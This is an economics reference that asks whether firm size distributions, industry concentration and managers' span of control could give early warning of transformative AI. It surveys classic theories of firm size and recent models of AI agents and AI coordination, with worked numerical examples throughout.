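# Firm size distributions as an early warning indicator of transformative AI

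## Firm size, concentration and span of control as possible warning signs

A firm size distribution shows how many firms an economy has at each size, from two-person shops to companies with hundreds of thousands of staff. Economists use it to study growth, trade and business cycles, and some now ask how advanced AI would affect it. Forecasters want to know whether changes in firm size, in the share of an industry that its largest firms hold, or in the number of people each manager supervises could give early warning of transformative AI.

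Human limits partly explain why firms are the size they are. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from two such limits. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words, so no central office can collect it. Herbert Simon added in 1955 that people can process only so much information, so even if headquarters had all the facts, the people there could not consider them all. Both limits favor leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI loosens both by turning local knowledge, such as a café manager's feel for neighborhood tastes, into data that headquarters can store and copy, and by letting headquarters analyze far more of it. They predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

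Other economists are less sure of the direction. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, note that large companies may have better access to computing power and closer ties to AI developers, while startups have no old workflows to rebuild. They also cite speculation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that one person could soon run a "unicorn", a startup worth at least a billion dollars. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's overview of the volume containing both papers, says some sectors could become more concentrated while others fragment.

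### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The core of this definition comes from Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, makes speed an explicit part of it. Because the definition is about AI's consequences, no score on a test of AI ability can show whether AI has become transformative. One proposed marker is growth in real output of at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age, though the agenda warns against expecting a sharp boundary in any single indicator. In July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned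 in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* that AI could bring a change of this size.

Here, a firm is all the workplaces under one ownership or control, and an establishment is a single workplace, such as a shop or factory. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* instead uses "enterprise" for the whole company and "firm" for the part of it within one industry and one geographic area, so a grocery chain with stores in Ohio and Texas could be one enterprise and two firms.

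Trends in size can depend on whether the unit measured is the firm or the establishment (a single workplace). In *Firm Growth through New Establishments*, Hyatt, Mukoyama and Sager (2022) found that average US firm size grew between 1990 and 2014 mainly because firms, especially very large ones, added establishments. Data on establishment size alone would have missed most of that growth.

Firm size can be measured by employees or sales. The glossary's employee count includes full-time and part-time staff on the payroll in mid-March but excludes the owners of unincorporated businesses. An AI agent that does the work of ten people would not increase this count.

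Concentration is how much of an industry's sales or employment belongs to its largest firms. Two common measures are C4, the combined share of the four largest firms, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, whose HHI is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with very many small, equal firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives larger firms more weight, so the HHI can change when C4 does not. Four firms with 25% each have a C4 of 100% and an HHI of 2,500. If one grows to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, C4 stays at 100% while the HHI rises to 5,200.

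Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. A large change in how firms supervise people could barely show up in data on firm size. For example, a firm with 1,000 front-line workers and a span of ten needs 100 first-level managers, ten managers above them and one chief executive, which makes 111 managers in three layers. If software lets each manager handle 32 people, the firm needs only 32 managers and one chief executive. It then has 70% fewer managers and one less layer, but its total headcount falls by only 7%, from 1,111 to 1,033.

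### The shape of the size distribution

Most firms are tiny, and a few giants employ a large share of the workforce. The United States had 5.58 million firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2023, according to the Census Bureau (2026). In 1997, firms with one to four employees were 55% of all firms and had under 6% of the jobs, while about 800 firms with 10,000 or more employees had 25% of the jobs, according to Census figures tabulated in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2018).

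Economists often describe this pattern with a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. The probability that a firm has at least s employees is

Pr(size ≥ s) = (s₀ / s)^α

where s₀ is the smallest size and α, the exponent, sets how quickly large firms become rare. On a graph with logarithmic scales the formula gives a straight line with slope −α. A lower exponent means more giants. When α is exactly 1 the pattern has the name Zipf's law, and firms at least ten times larger are ten times rarer.

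*Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (Axtell, 2001) gives the best-known estimate of the exponent for US firms, 1.059 in 1997. At that value, a tenfold increase in size makes firms about 11.5 times rarer. The counts in Axtell's preprint, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (2001), allow a rough check. Each threshold in the table below is about nine times the previous one, so under Zipf's law the number of firms should fall by a factor of about nine at each step.

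| Employees (at least) | US firms, 1997 | Factor by which the count falls |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 841,288 | – |
| 122 | 75,824 | 11.1 |
| 1,094 | 7,408 | 10.2 |
| 9,842 | 842 | 8.8 |
| 88,574 | 54 | 15.6 |

The rule holds fairly well through the middle of the size range but breaks down at the top, where there are fewer very large firms than it predicts. Axtell got similar exponents when he measured size by revenue (1.039) and when he added 15.5 million businesses with no employees (0.963). The preprint also shows why lists of public companies are a poor substitute for a census. The average firm in Compustat, a database of public companies, had 4,605 employees.

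Kondo and colleagues dispute the power law. They repeated Axtell's method, which groups firms into 13 size classes and draws a line through them, and got an exponent of 1.057, almost exactly his result. When they instead fitted the curve to data on individual firms, the exponent was 0.61. It was 1.05 for firms with at least ten employees, 1.01 for those with at least 1,000 and 1.23 for those with at least 10,000, whereas a true power law would give the same exponent at every cutoff. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, fitted better than the power law except at cutoffs of roughly 25 to 200 employees, and combinations of the two fitted better still. In the published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), they maintained that the lognormal fits better than the pure power law.

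Forecasters can still use the rule of thumb that medium and large firms become ten times rarer as they get ten times larger. But exponents are comparable only when the method and cutoff are the same, since changing the method alone can move the exponent from 1.06 to 0.61.

Estimated with the same method, the exponent has hardly changed. Kondo and colleagues put it at 0.61 for 1982 and 0.62 for 2012, although personal computers and the internet spread through American business in between. The exponent is probably too insensitive to reflect even a major technology, since average firm size grew over much of the same period. If it is sensitive enough, its stability would be useful for early warning, because a real break would stand out.

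Average firm size also has problems. In a pure power law with exponent α, the mean is α/(α − 1) times the smallest size. That is 18 times at an exponent of 1.059 and 11 times at 1.10, and there is no finite mean at 1 or below. Real economies always have a finite average, but a few very large firms can change it a lot. *Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2006) discusses the related difficulty of saying what a "typical" firm is.

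### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose an industry has ten firms, each with 100 employees and a tenth of the market. Its HHI is 1,000, as in an example from the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000). If AI then lets every firm produce the same output with 50 employees, mean firm size halves, but the HHI stays at 1,000 and C4 stays at 40% because market shares haven't changed. A forecaster who watched only concentration would miss the fall in firm size.

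Average firm size can also stay the same while the distribution changes. Suppose 20,000 people work in 1,000 firms, of which 990 have ten employees and ten have 1,010. Then 100 of the ten-person firms close and 100 two-person firms open. The 800 workers left over join the ten largest firms, which grow to 1,090 employees each. The table compares the industry before and after these changes, with shares measured by employment.

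| Industry | Mean size | C4 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 firms of 100 | 100 | 40% | 1,000 |
| The same 10 firms at 50 | 50 | 40% | 1,000 |
| 990 firms of 10, and 10 of 1,010 | 20 | 20.2% | 258 |
| 100 firms of 2, 890 of 10, and 10 of 1,090 | 20 | 21.8% | 299 |

In the second industry, both ends of the distribution have grown at the expense of the middle, and the mean has not changed. This is roughly what would happen if AI helped very small startups and very large incumbents at the same time. Detecting it would require looking at the full distribution or at several measures together.

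Sales and employment can also diverge. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues found in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* that information technology increased firms' sales more than their employment, a pattern known as scale without mass. If AI has the same effect, firms' sales could grow while their employment stays flat or falls.

### Four tests for an early warning indicator

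An early warning indicator is a measurement that changes before the event it signals, does so early enough for people to act, and seldom changes for other reasons. The figures must also be published soon enough to be useful. The rest of this reference applies these four tests to firm size, concentration and span of control.

1. The direction is known in advance. If a forecaster would accept both larger and smaller firms as evidence of transformative AI, then almost any data would confirm it. The disagreement between Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect larger firms, and economists who see openings for tiny ones is therefore a serious problem. A prediction about a particular group, such as new firms in software, may be easier to defend than one about the whole economy.

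2. The change comes before the event. Transformative AI is by definition a change in the economy, and a reorganization of firms could simply be part of it. In their research agenda Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the HHI and the rate of company formation among the things to track, but as signs of how AI is reshaping industries. It is financial markets that they credit with possible early signals. A lead is more plausible among new firms, which can design their work around AI from the first day, than among incumbents that must first take apart what they have.

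3. False alarms are rare. If two of the ten equal firms merge, the HHI jumps from 1,000 to 1,200 with no help from AI. The number of US businesses without employees, where one-person companies built on AI would show up, is another example. It went from Axtell's 15.5 million in 1997 to 30.4 million in 2023, according to the Census Bureau (2025). That is nearly a doubling in 26 years, and only the last of those years came after the release of ChatGPT.

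4. The data arrive in time. The Census Bureau released its main yearly series on firm creation and job flows for 2023, the *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics* (2025), on September 25, 2025, almost 21 months after the year had ended. Such a delay did little harm when technologies took decades to spread. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers of the July 2026 statement, warns that AI may leave societies only a few years to adapt, and a delay of nearly two years would use up much of that time.

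## Why firms have the size they do

Predicting whether AI will make firms larger or smaller requires a theory of what limits their size now. Economists developed several such theories long before modern AI. Some explain why a single firm stops growing, and others explain why a few firms become thousands of times larger than the rest. The theories also differ on what better technology would change.

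### Making or buying

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production without managers. Economists of the time described an economy coordinated by prices, in which workers move to whichever industry pays more for their kind of labor. Inside a company, though, people change departments because a manager tells them to.

His answer was that using the market is costly, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. A long-term contract avoids some of this work, but the longer it runs, the harder it is for the buyer to specify in advance what the supplier should do. Employment avoids this problem because the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later.

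That raises the opposite question of why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Coase thought that each additional transaction might cost more to organize than the last, and that the person in charge would make worse use of staff and materials as the number of transactions grew. Large firms might also have to pay more for labor if people prefer to work for small ones. So a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it.

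Suppose, as a made-up example, that organizing a firm's nth transaction internally costs n/100 dollars, while each market purchase costs $10 in searching and haggling. The firm grows to 1,000 transactions, where the two costs are equal. If the telephone cuts internal costs by a fifth, the firm grows to 1,250. But the telephone also makes it easier to deal with suppliers. If it cuts market costs by a fifth too, to $8, the firm goes back to 1,000, and if it cuts them to $6, the firm shrinks to 750.

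Coase wrote that the telephone and telegraph tend to make firms larger. He added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using the market by more. Forecasters therefore cannot use his theory to predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller until someone works out which cost AI cuts more. Coase expected organizing costs to rise with distance, with the variety of a firm's activities and with unstable prices, so if AI mainly lowers these costs, companies with many scattered sites should have the most to gain.

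Coase's idea of size also fits business statistics poorly. For him, a firm is larger when it organizes more transactions itself, so a company that used software to take over work from its suppliers would grow in this sense without hiring anyone. He expected a growing firm to reach a point where adding a new product costs less than making more of the old one. Such growth makes the firm larger but need not raise concentration in any industry. Firms can also grow for reasons unrelated to technology. Coase noted that a sales tax makes firms larger because it falls on purchases from other firms but not on work done in-house.

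*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986; full article 1987) argued that information technology would have a predictable effect. Under its electronic markets hypothesis, cheaper information processing shifts coordination from managers to markets. Outside suppliers usually produce more cheaply than a firm can itself, because they can spread their equipment over many buyers. But coordination costs more in a market, since a buyer has to compare suppliers and guard against dishonest ones. Information technology lowers coordination costs both within firms and in markets, but it helps markets more because their coordination costs are higher.

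Suppose a part costs $60 to produce at an outside supplier plus $40 in coordination, or $80 to produce in-house plus $15 in coordination. The firm makes the part itself, for $95 instead of $100. If software then halves both coordination costs, buying costs $80 and making costs $87.50, so the firm buys. In the telephone example, equal percentage cuts left the firm's size unchanged because that example had no production costs.

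Malone and colleagues drew their main evidence from airlines. With computerized reservation systems, the share of bookings made through travel agents rather than the airlines' own sales departments doubled from 35% to 70%. This change in who sold the tickets is poor evidence about firm size, since the airlines could have stayed as large as before. Two airlines, United and American, also owned reservation systems that travel agents used. United's system at first sold only United flights, and American's listed every airline but put American flights at the top. Competitors and regulators eventually made both drop the bias, but United and American went on charging other airlines for the service. More use of markets can therefore leave a few large firms in a strong position.

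They also expected that where a product is made to order and hard to describe, firms would use computers for closer ties with a single supplier or between their own departments. Even here they thought technology would favor markets over time, because flexible factories make customization cheaper and electronic links make complex descriptions easier to send. Strictly, the hypothesis is about the share of coordination that goes through markets, which no measure of firm size captures directly. If it is read as a forecast of smaller firms, the growth in average US firm size between 1990 and 2014 counts against it.

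### One manager's talent

*On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) explains firm size by differences in people's managerial talent. Each person either runs a firm or works for someone who does. Earlier theory assumed that every firm would operate at the scale where production was cheapest. In a thread on Lucas's work, the economist Luis Garicano (2023) called that assumption reasonable for plants but not for firms. A company that has outgrown one factory can open another. In Lucas's model, a firm's growth is limited because one manager's talent is spread over more and more workers.

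A simplified version makes this concrete. Let a firm with n workers produce z × n^0.8, where z combines the manager's talent with the available technology. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the workforce raises output by only 74%. The manager hires until one more worker adds exactly as much output as the wage, w:

0.8z / n^0.2 = w, so n = (0.8z / w)^5

With z at 5 and the wage at 1, the best workforce is 4^5, or 1,024 people. If z rises by 10% at this firm alone, the best workforce becomes 4.4^5, or 1,649 people, an increase of 61%. Because of the fifth power, a manager with twice the talent employs 32 times as many people. An exponent of 0.8 is not unusual, since research on economic development uses values between 0.65 and 0.85, according to Hugo Hopenhayn. Over that range, the same 10% rise in z would enlarge the firm by between 31% and 89%.

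If z rises by 10% for every manager at once, each firm would want 61% more workers at the old wage, but there are no extra workers to hire. Firms bid against each other until the wage has also risen by 10%. This returns the ratio z/w, and therefore the size of every firm, to its original level. Nobody has a reason to change roles either. A manager's profit in this example is always a quarter of the wage bill, so running a firm pays better than a job only for someone who would employ more than four people, and those are the same people as before. Output, wages and profits are all 10% higher, and the size distribution is unchanged.

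This is a serious problem for the proposed signal, because a technology could double everyone's productivity without changing firm sizes. To change them, it would have to help some firms more than others or alter the exponent, which describes how well a manager's talent extends to a larger workforce. At an exponent of 0.85, a manager with twice the talent would employ about 100 times as many people instead of 32. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) apply the same distinction to AI, where better coordination raises the optimal size of a firm but greater competence alone does not.

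In Lucas's full model, which includes capital, economic growth can change average firm size. If machines are a poor substitute for labor, accumulating them raises wages relative to what managers earn. The least successful managers then close their firms and take jobs, which raises average firm size. So a gradual rise in average size could come from ordinary growth.

### Problems passed upward

Lucas's model represents everything that limits a manager with a single exponent, but doesn't explain where those limits come from. Garicano's own model, from 2000, describes how managers spend their time. Workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Chatterji and colleagues explain that this is meant to keep routine questions away from experts, whose time is scarce. They quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, describing this approach in 1924: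 "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

The span of control follows from two numbers. Let each worker meet one problem in a given period, pass up a share p of these problems, and take up h of the manager's time with each one:

span = 1 / (h × p)

If workers pass 40% of their problems up to the manager and each of those problems takes a quarter of the manager's available time, one worker uses a tenth of that time, and the manager's span is 10 workers. Halving either the share of problems passed up or the time each one takes raises the span to 20.

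But firms also choose how much their workers know, so p depends on costs. It makes sense to train workers for common problems and leave rare ones to the manager. Suppose further training always removes the same fraction of the problems a worker still can't solve. The firm trains until the cost of a little more training, c, equals the value of the manager's time it would save, h × p × m, where m is the value of each unit of that time. The share passed up is then p = c / (h × m). Setting c at 0.1 and m at 1 gives the 40% above.

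| Change | h | Passed up | Solved by workers | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 40% | 60% | 10 |
| Knowledge costs half as much | 0.25 | 20% | 80% | 20 |
| Communication costs half as much, same training | 0.125 | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Communication costs half as much, less training | 0.125 | 80% | 20% | 10 |

When knowledge is easier to learn or look up, workers make more decisions on their own, and their manager has time for more people. Easier communication moves decisions up to the manager, because asking becomes a good substitute for knowing the answer. In the last row, workers ask so much more often that the gain in span disappears. The exact cancellation depends on the numbers and assumptions here, but the two effects always work in opposite directions.

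AI could make knowledge easier to acquire, as when a chatbot answers an employee's technical question, or make communication easier, as when software condenses twenty reports into a page for the boss. A wider span would be consistent with both, and who makes decisions could shift a lot even if the span stayed the same, so a forecaster would also want to know how many decisions employees make without asking. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's forecast that local managers will lose freedom rests mainly on easier communication with headquarters.

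### Random growth and the slow upper tail

Gabaix (2016) points out in *Power Laws in Economics* that most theories of a firm's best size would not produce Zipf's law. The usual explanation for the power law is accumulated luck. It begins with Robert Gibrat's 1931 rule that a firm's expected growth rate, and the spread around it, are the same at every size. Under this rule alone, firm sizes follow a lognormal distribution that grows more unequal indefinitely. Adding a minimum size lets the distribution settle into a power law.

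A toy economy shows why. Each year a third of the firms double in size and two-thirds halve, except that no firm can fall below one employee. Out of three firms with four employees, one grows to eight and two shrink to two, so their total employment stays at 12 and average growth is zero. For the distribution to be stable, as many firms must grow from four employees to eight as shrink from eight to four. Since a third of the four-employee firms grow and two-thirds of the eight-employee firms shrink, there must be half as many firms with eight employees as with four. The same reasoning applies at every size, so firms twice as large are half as common, which is Zipf's law.

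Random growth can produce other exponents too. Gabaix argues that values near 1 arise because a very low minimum size pushes the exponent down toward 1, the limit it must stay above for average size to be finite. If the average firm in a pure power law is 20 times as large as the smallest, the exponent α is 1.053, and if average size then doubles, α falls only to 1.026. This may be one reason the US exponent has hardly moved in decades, though US firm sizes fit a power law only roughly.

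Random growth is compatible with Lucas's model, since z could rise and fall by chance. A firm whose z rose by 4% relative to wages would want about 22% more workers.

If all firms have the same average growth rate, that rate can't stay above the growth of the whole economy, so a firm would need either centuries or extraordinary luck to become a giant. *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth* (Luttmer, 2007) calculates how long this would take. In its model, a firm grows by copying its blueprints, which can be thought of as a chain copying a successful store. When the model is set to match the US size distribution and the rate at which new firms appear, about 10% a year, half of the firms with more than 10,000 employees would be over 750 years old, whereas their actual median age was about 75.

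Luttmer compared this with the histories of 25 large US companies. Had Procter & Gamble begun with two people in 1837 and grown at the same rate as the US population, it would have had about 37 employees in 2004. The 25 companies grew by an average of 18% a year, and fastest while they were small. He therefore let new firms in the model start with unusually good blueprints and expand quickly until the advantage wore off, which brings the ages of the model's large firms much closer to those of real ones.

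Even fast-growing firms take years to become large employers. A firm with ten employees whose workforce grows 18% a year needs about 42 years to reach 10,000. If its workforce doubled every year, it would still need about ten years. New companies built around AI could therefore transform an industry well before they appeared among the largest employers.

In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) studied how quickly such distributions respond when conditions change. They focused on top incomes but expected their methods to be useful elsewhere, and they name firm sizes as another use of random-growth theory. They found that standard models adjust extremely slowly, especially in the upper tail. In the simplest case, where a minimum size is the only stabilizing force, half of the remaining adjustment takes about 5.5/(α²σ²) years, where σ is the standard deviation of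 yearly growth rates. With α at 1.06 and σ at 30%, that is roughly 55 years. This is an average, and the largest sizes take longer.

A slow thickening of the upper tail can also be a false alarm, because it might mean only that an economy is developing as others have. According to research summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026), the tail thickens as countries become richer, both over time and across countries. In the accompanying model, the distribution gradually approaches Zipf's law even though Gibrat's rule holds.

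The size distribution can change quickly only if Gibrat's rule fails, and Gabaix and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. One is that a group grows much faster than everyone else, like the young firms in Luttmer's revised model. The other is a shock that favors those already at the top, which in theory can change the distribution immediately. A higher exponent in Lucas's model would have this effect, because it enlarges the best managers' firms by the greatest proportion. Real companies would still need time to hire and reorganize. But if the upper tail thickened within a few years, ordinary random growth would be a poor explanation, and a forecaster would next have to rule out a wave of mergers.

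## What models of advanced AI predict for firm size

The older theories start from the limits of human managers and workers. Since 2023, economists have built models in which AI loosens those limits. In these models, firms grow, shrink, or first shrink and then become enormous, depending on what AI does best.

### Headquarters takes over local decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive their forecast of larger firms from a model of ownership. In their example, a café company has a headquarters and two local managers. All three can put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning which dishes a neighborhood likes. People try harder when they expect to keep more of the gain, and how much they keep depends on who owns the cafés. The best ownership arrangement brings out the most valuable effort overall.

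The parties divide the profit by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add across all the orders in which the group could form. A manager who makes extra effort therefore receives the sum of a third of what the effort would add if all three parties worked together, a sixth of what it would add if the manager worked only with headquarters, and half of what it would add if the manager worked alone.

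Ownership makes no difference when all three work together, since the group then has both cafés. To compare the other cases, let extra effort be worth 1 when the manager and headquarters have one café between them. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes the effort worth λ, but a manager without headquarters has no café and earns nothing. The manager's reward is then λ/6. If each manager owns a café, effort is worth 1 with headquarters and a smaller amount, α, without it, for a reward of 1/6 + α/2. Managers have the stronger incentive under headquarters ownership when λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2, or

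λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters should own the cafés if coordination raises the value of a manager's effort by more than three times the percentage of that value the manager could get alone. If the manager could get 20% alone, the condition holds when coordination raises the value by more than 60%. Headquarters can be the better owner even when the condition fails, because owning the cafés always gives it more reason to invest.

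Hayek's local knowledge changes who should own the cafés. Suppose each café is useless without know-how that only its manager has. Headquarters and one manager then can't run the other manager's café, even if headquarters owns it, so there is nothing to coordinate and the managers should own the cafés. If AI turns the know-how into data, headquarters can own the data as well as the cafés, and the earlier condition applies again.

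Simon's limit on processing matters when there are many cafés. If headquarters can keep track of only K out of N, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 6.0 if headquarters can track 20 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can track all 100.

This prediction is about who owns workplaces, and firm size can change without any hiring. If 100 independent owners each have a café with ten staff and one company buys them all, average firm size rises from 10 to 1,000, while the average establishment still has ten staff. The model has only one headquarters and a fixed number of cafés, so it can predict the direction of change in firm size but not how many rival chains would survive.

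Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give several reasons why AI might not centralize firms. People still have an advantage in rare situations with little data, and in work that depends on touch or on reading faces. A distant computer may respond too slowly for trading or combat. Merger control, privacy law and professional licensing can block centralization, and the public may want a human judge or therapist whatever the cost. AI could also carry knowledge from headquarters to local managers, which would make independent cafés, for example, more viable.

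They expect most of these obstacles to shrink as AI improves, but they do not expect centralization to rise steadily, because local decision-makers do well in turbulent times. This may make centralization less useful as an early warning sign, since the years just before AI becomes transformative, when a forecaster would need the signal, could well be turbulent.

### Cheaper markets and smaller firms

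AI could also make it easier to buy from other firms. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) studies AI agents that search, negotiate and pay on behalf of a person or company. Coase saw searching and contracting as the cost of using the market, and an agent could do both very cheaply. It can also conduct many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because its time costs so little.

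Models of advanced AI predict large changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't forecast firm size. AI agents could reduce the cost of buying from other companies, but they could also reduce the cost of managing a company by doing internal work such as scheduling and monitoring. Firms would shrink only if agents cut the cost of buying by more than the cost of managing, as Coase argued about the telephone.

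Shahidi and colleagues also describe how agents could make markets worse. When job seekers use AI to send huge numbers of tailored applications, employers have to spend more on screening. Sellers may respond to better shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. The internet offers a precedent for caution, since many economists expected it to eliminate price differences between sellers and it largely failed to.

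Greater use of markets would not necessarily reduce concentration. If the best agents come from companies that train their own AI models, the supply of agents could become as concentrated as the supply of models. A shopping platform that provides its customers' agents could also steer those customers toward its own products, as United and American once did with their reservation systems. An economy could then have many small buyers and sellers and a few very large intermediaries.

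Chatterji and colleagues add a reason for firms to outsource more. Companies keep some work in-house because a supplier might copy their ideas. If AI can work out a competitor's trade secrets anyway, keeping the work in-house protects those ideas much less. They also suggest that startups might need less capital, so investors could spread their money over more of them. That would change the sizes at which firms start, but not necessarily the sizes they reach. A founder who builds a business with many AI workers will probably face rivals who can get the same workers for almost nothing.

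### AI as worker and as expert

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to Garicano's model, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve up to experts. In this version, a worker who can solve a fraction z of problems passes up the other 1 − z, so an expert can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers, where h is again the share of the expert's time that each question takes. The AI agents all have the same knowledge, and each can replace a person with that knowledge who is a worker, an expert or working alone.

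The effect on firm size depends on whether AI can solve as many problems as a worker or as an expert. In the paper's illustrations, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is 0.5. Before AI, the best expert supports about 8.5 of the most knowledgeable workers. If AI can solve 42.5% of problems, it takes over routine work and the best experts switch to supervising it. This AI needs help more often than their previous teams did, so each expert can support only 3.5 AI workers. The experts who used to help the least knowledgeable workers get larger teams. If AI can solve 85% of problems, the best expert can support 13.3 AI workers.

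A two-layer firm here is an expert and a team, so firm size follows the span of control. An expert with 13 AI workers would still appear in a count of employees as a firm of one. As AI improves, the best experts' firms first become smaller than they were before AI, then larger. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the optimal span of control similarly falls and then rises as the automation of workers' tasks improves.

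Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but that there is always more work to do. In an extension of their model where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than AI loses their job. Hierarchies still survive, because the most knowledgeable people handle the problems AI can't solve.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI should favor large firms in industries where knowledge is stable and small firms where it quickly goes out of date. It starts from the idea that instructions lose some of their content at each layer of a hierarchy. If 90% gets through each layer, 66% is left after four layers, whereas at 98% per layer, 92% is left. By raising this share, AI supervision could make much larger firms workable. But a firm also has to update its internal systems when knowledge changes, and the cost of doing so grows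 faster than the firm. Average firm size across the economy might not change, so a forecaster would have to compare industries.

### Competence and coordination

The most detailed predictions come from Imas and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind. They separate two abilities that most discussions of AI progress combine. Competence is how well a person or AI does tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well they work with others. In the paper's main example, a firm with m members, human or AI, has

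output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

where L is the firm's competence and y is the average coordination of its members. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of splitting attention among them. When y is below 1, the cost is larger and grows with the firm.

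The best size is the one with the highest output per member. In logarithms, adding a member brings a gain of 1.75/(1 + m)² from dividing up the work and a loss of (1 − y)/(1 + m) from worse coordination. The two are equal when 1 + m = 1.75/(1 − y), so

best size = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The formula gives a best size of 6 members when y is 0.75, 16.5 when it is 0.9 and 174 when it is 0.99. Once y reaches 1, output per member keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no finite best size. Competence does not appear in the formula because it raises output by the same proportion at every size.

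Their small example economy shows the difference. It begins with six coders who are poor at writing. Together they produce 5.0 units each, compared with 3.6 alone. Twelve coders would do better as two firms of six than as one firm of twelve. Adding six writers who are poor at coding lets firms mix the two skills, which raises output to 13.8 units each, but the best size is still six. The firms grow only when each hires a coordinator, who is bad at coding and writing but has a coordination score of 0.97. This raises each firm's average coordination score from 0.75 to 0.78 and the best size to seven.

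The same holds for AI. In the example, an AI with roughly average human coordination forms firms of about seven copies. Making it better than every human at coding and writing does not change that number. If its coordination rises above 1 instead, one giant AI firm takes over the large market, even if the AI's task skills are modest.

AI might eventually coordinate better than people, who have limited attention, find much of what they know hard to explain, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI model can share their complete working state and pursue the same goal. So far, though, Imas and colleagues find that AI teams coordinate poorly. They cite 2026 experiments by Ord in which coordination, measured by how fast output grows with the number of agents, was between 0.48 and 0.68. In their formula, that would mean AI firms of two to four copies. They add that the measure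 leaves out an important benefit of teams, finishing sooner.

Two models of AI and firm size draw on a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use it to support centralization, since poor teamwork among agents is a reason to concentrate decisions and a single strong agent often does as well as a team. In the other model, poor teamwork keeps AI firms small. The study fits both models, so it can't settle which way firm size will go.

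### Shrinking, jumping and shrinking again

Imas and colleagues describe a path on which firms first shrink, then jump to giant size and then shrink again.

Firms can shrink at first because AI's task skills improve before its coordination does, so replacing people with AI lowers a firm's average coordination. Suppose a firm's employees average 0.78 on coordination and the AI scores 0.6. If AI replaces half the employees, the average falls to 0.69 and the best firm size drops from about 7 to 4.6.

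Firms grow as AI gets better at coordination. Once AI coordinates better than people, this growth becomes self-reinforcing, because larger firms benefit more from good coordination and therefore use a higher share of AI, which further raises their average coordination score. When that score is above 1, one firm can produce the same output with fewer resources than several firms could. For example, at a score of 1.05, ten large firms of equal size would need about 12% more resources than a single firm.

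After that, further improvement lets the giant firm make the same amount with fewer AI copies, and lower prices do not increase sales enough to keep all the copies in use.

The table shows this calculation for a made-up industry in which every firm consists of AI copies with a competence of 4. Together the firms sell a million units. For simplicity, that total stays the same even when costs fall.

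| Coordination | AI copies per firm | Number of firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 15,100 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3,900 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 270 | 38 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 25 | 400 |
| 1.01 | 39,100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1.05 | 26,100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1.20 | 7,300 | 1 | 10,000 |

Between 0.999 and 1.01, the average firm becomes 22 times larger, while the whole industry shrinks from about 43,800 AI copies to 39,100. The average jumps because one firm takes over the work of 25, so the change would barely show in data on the industry's total size.

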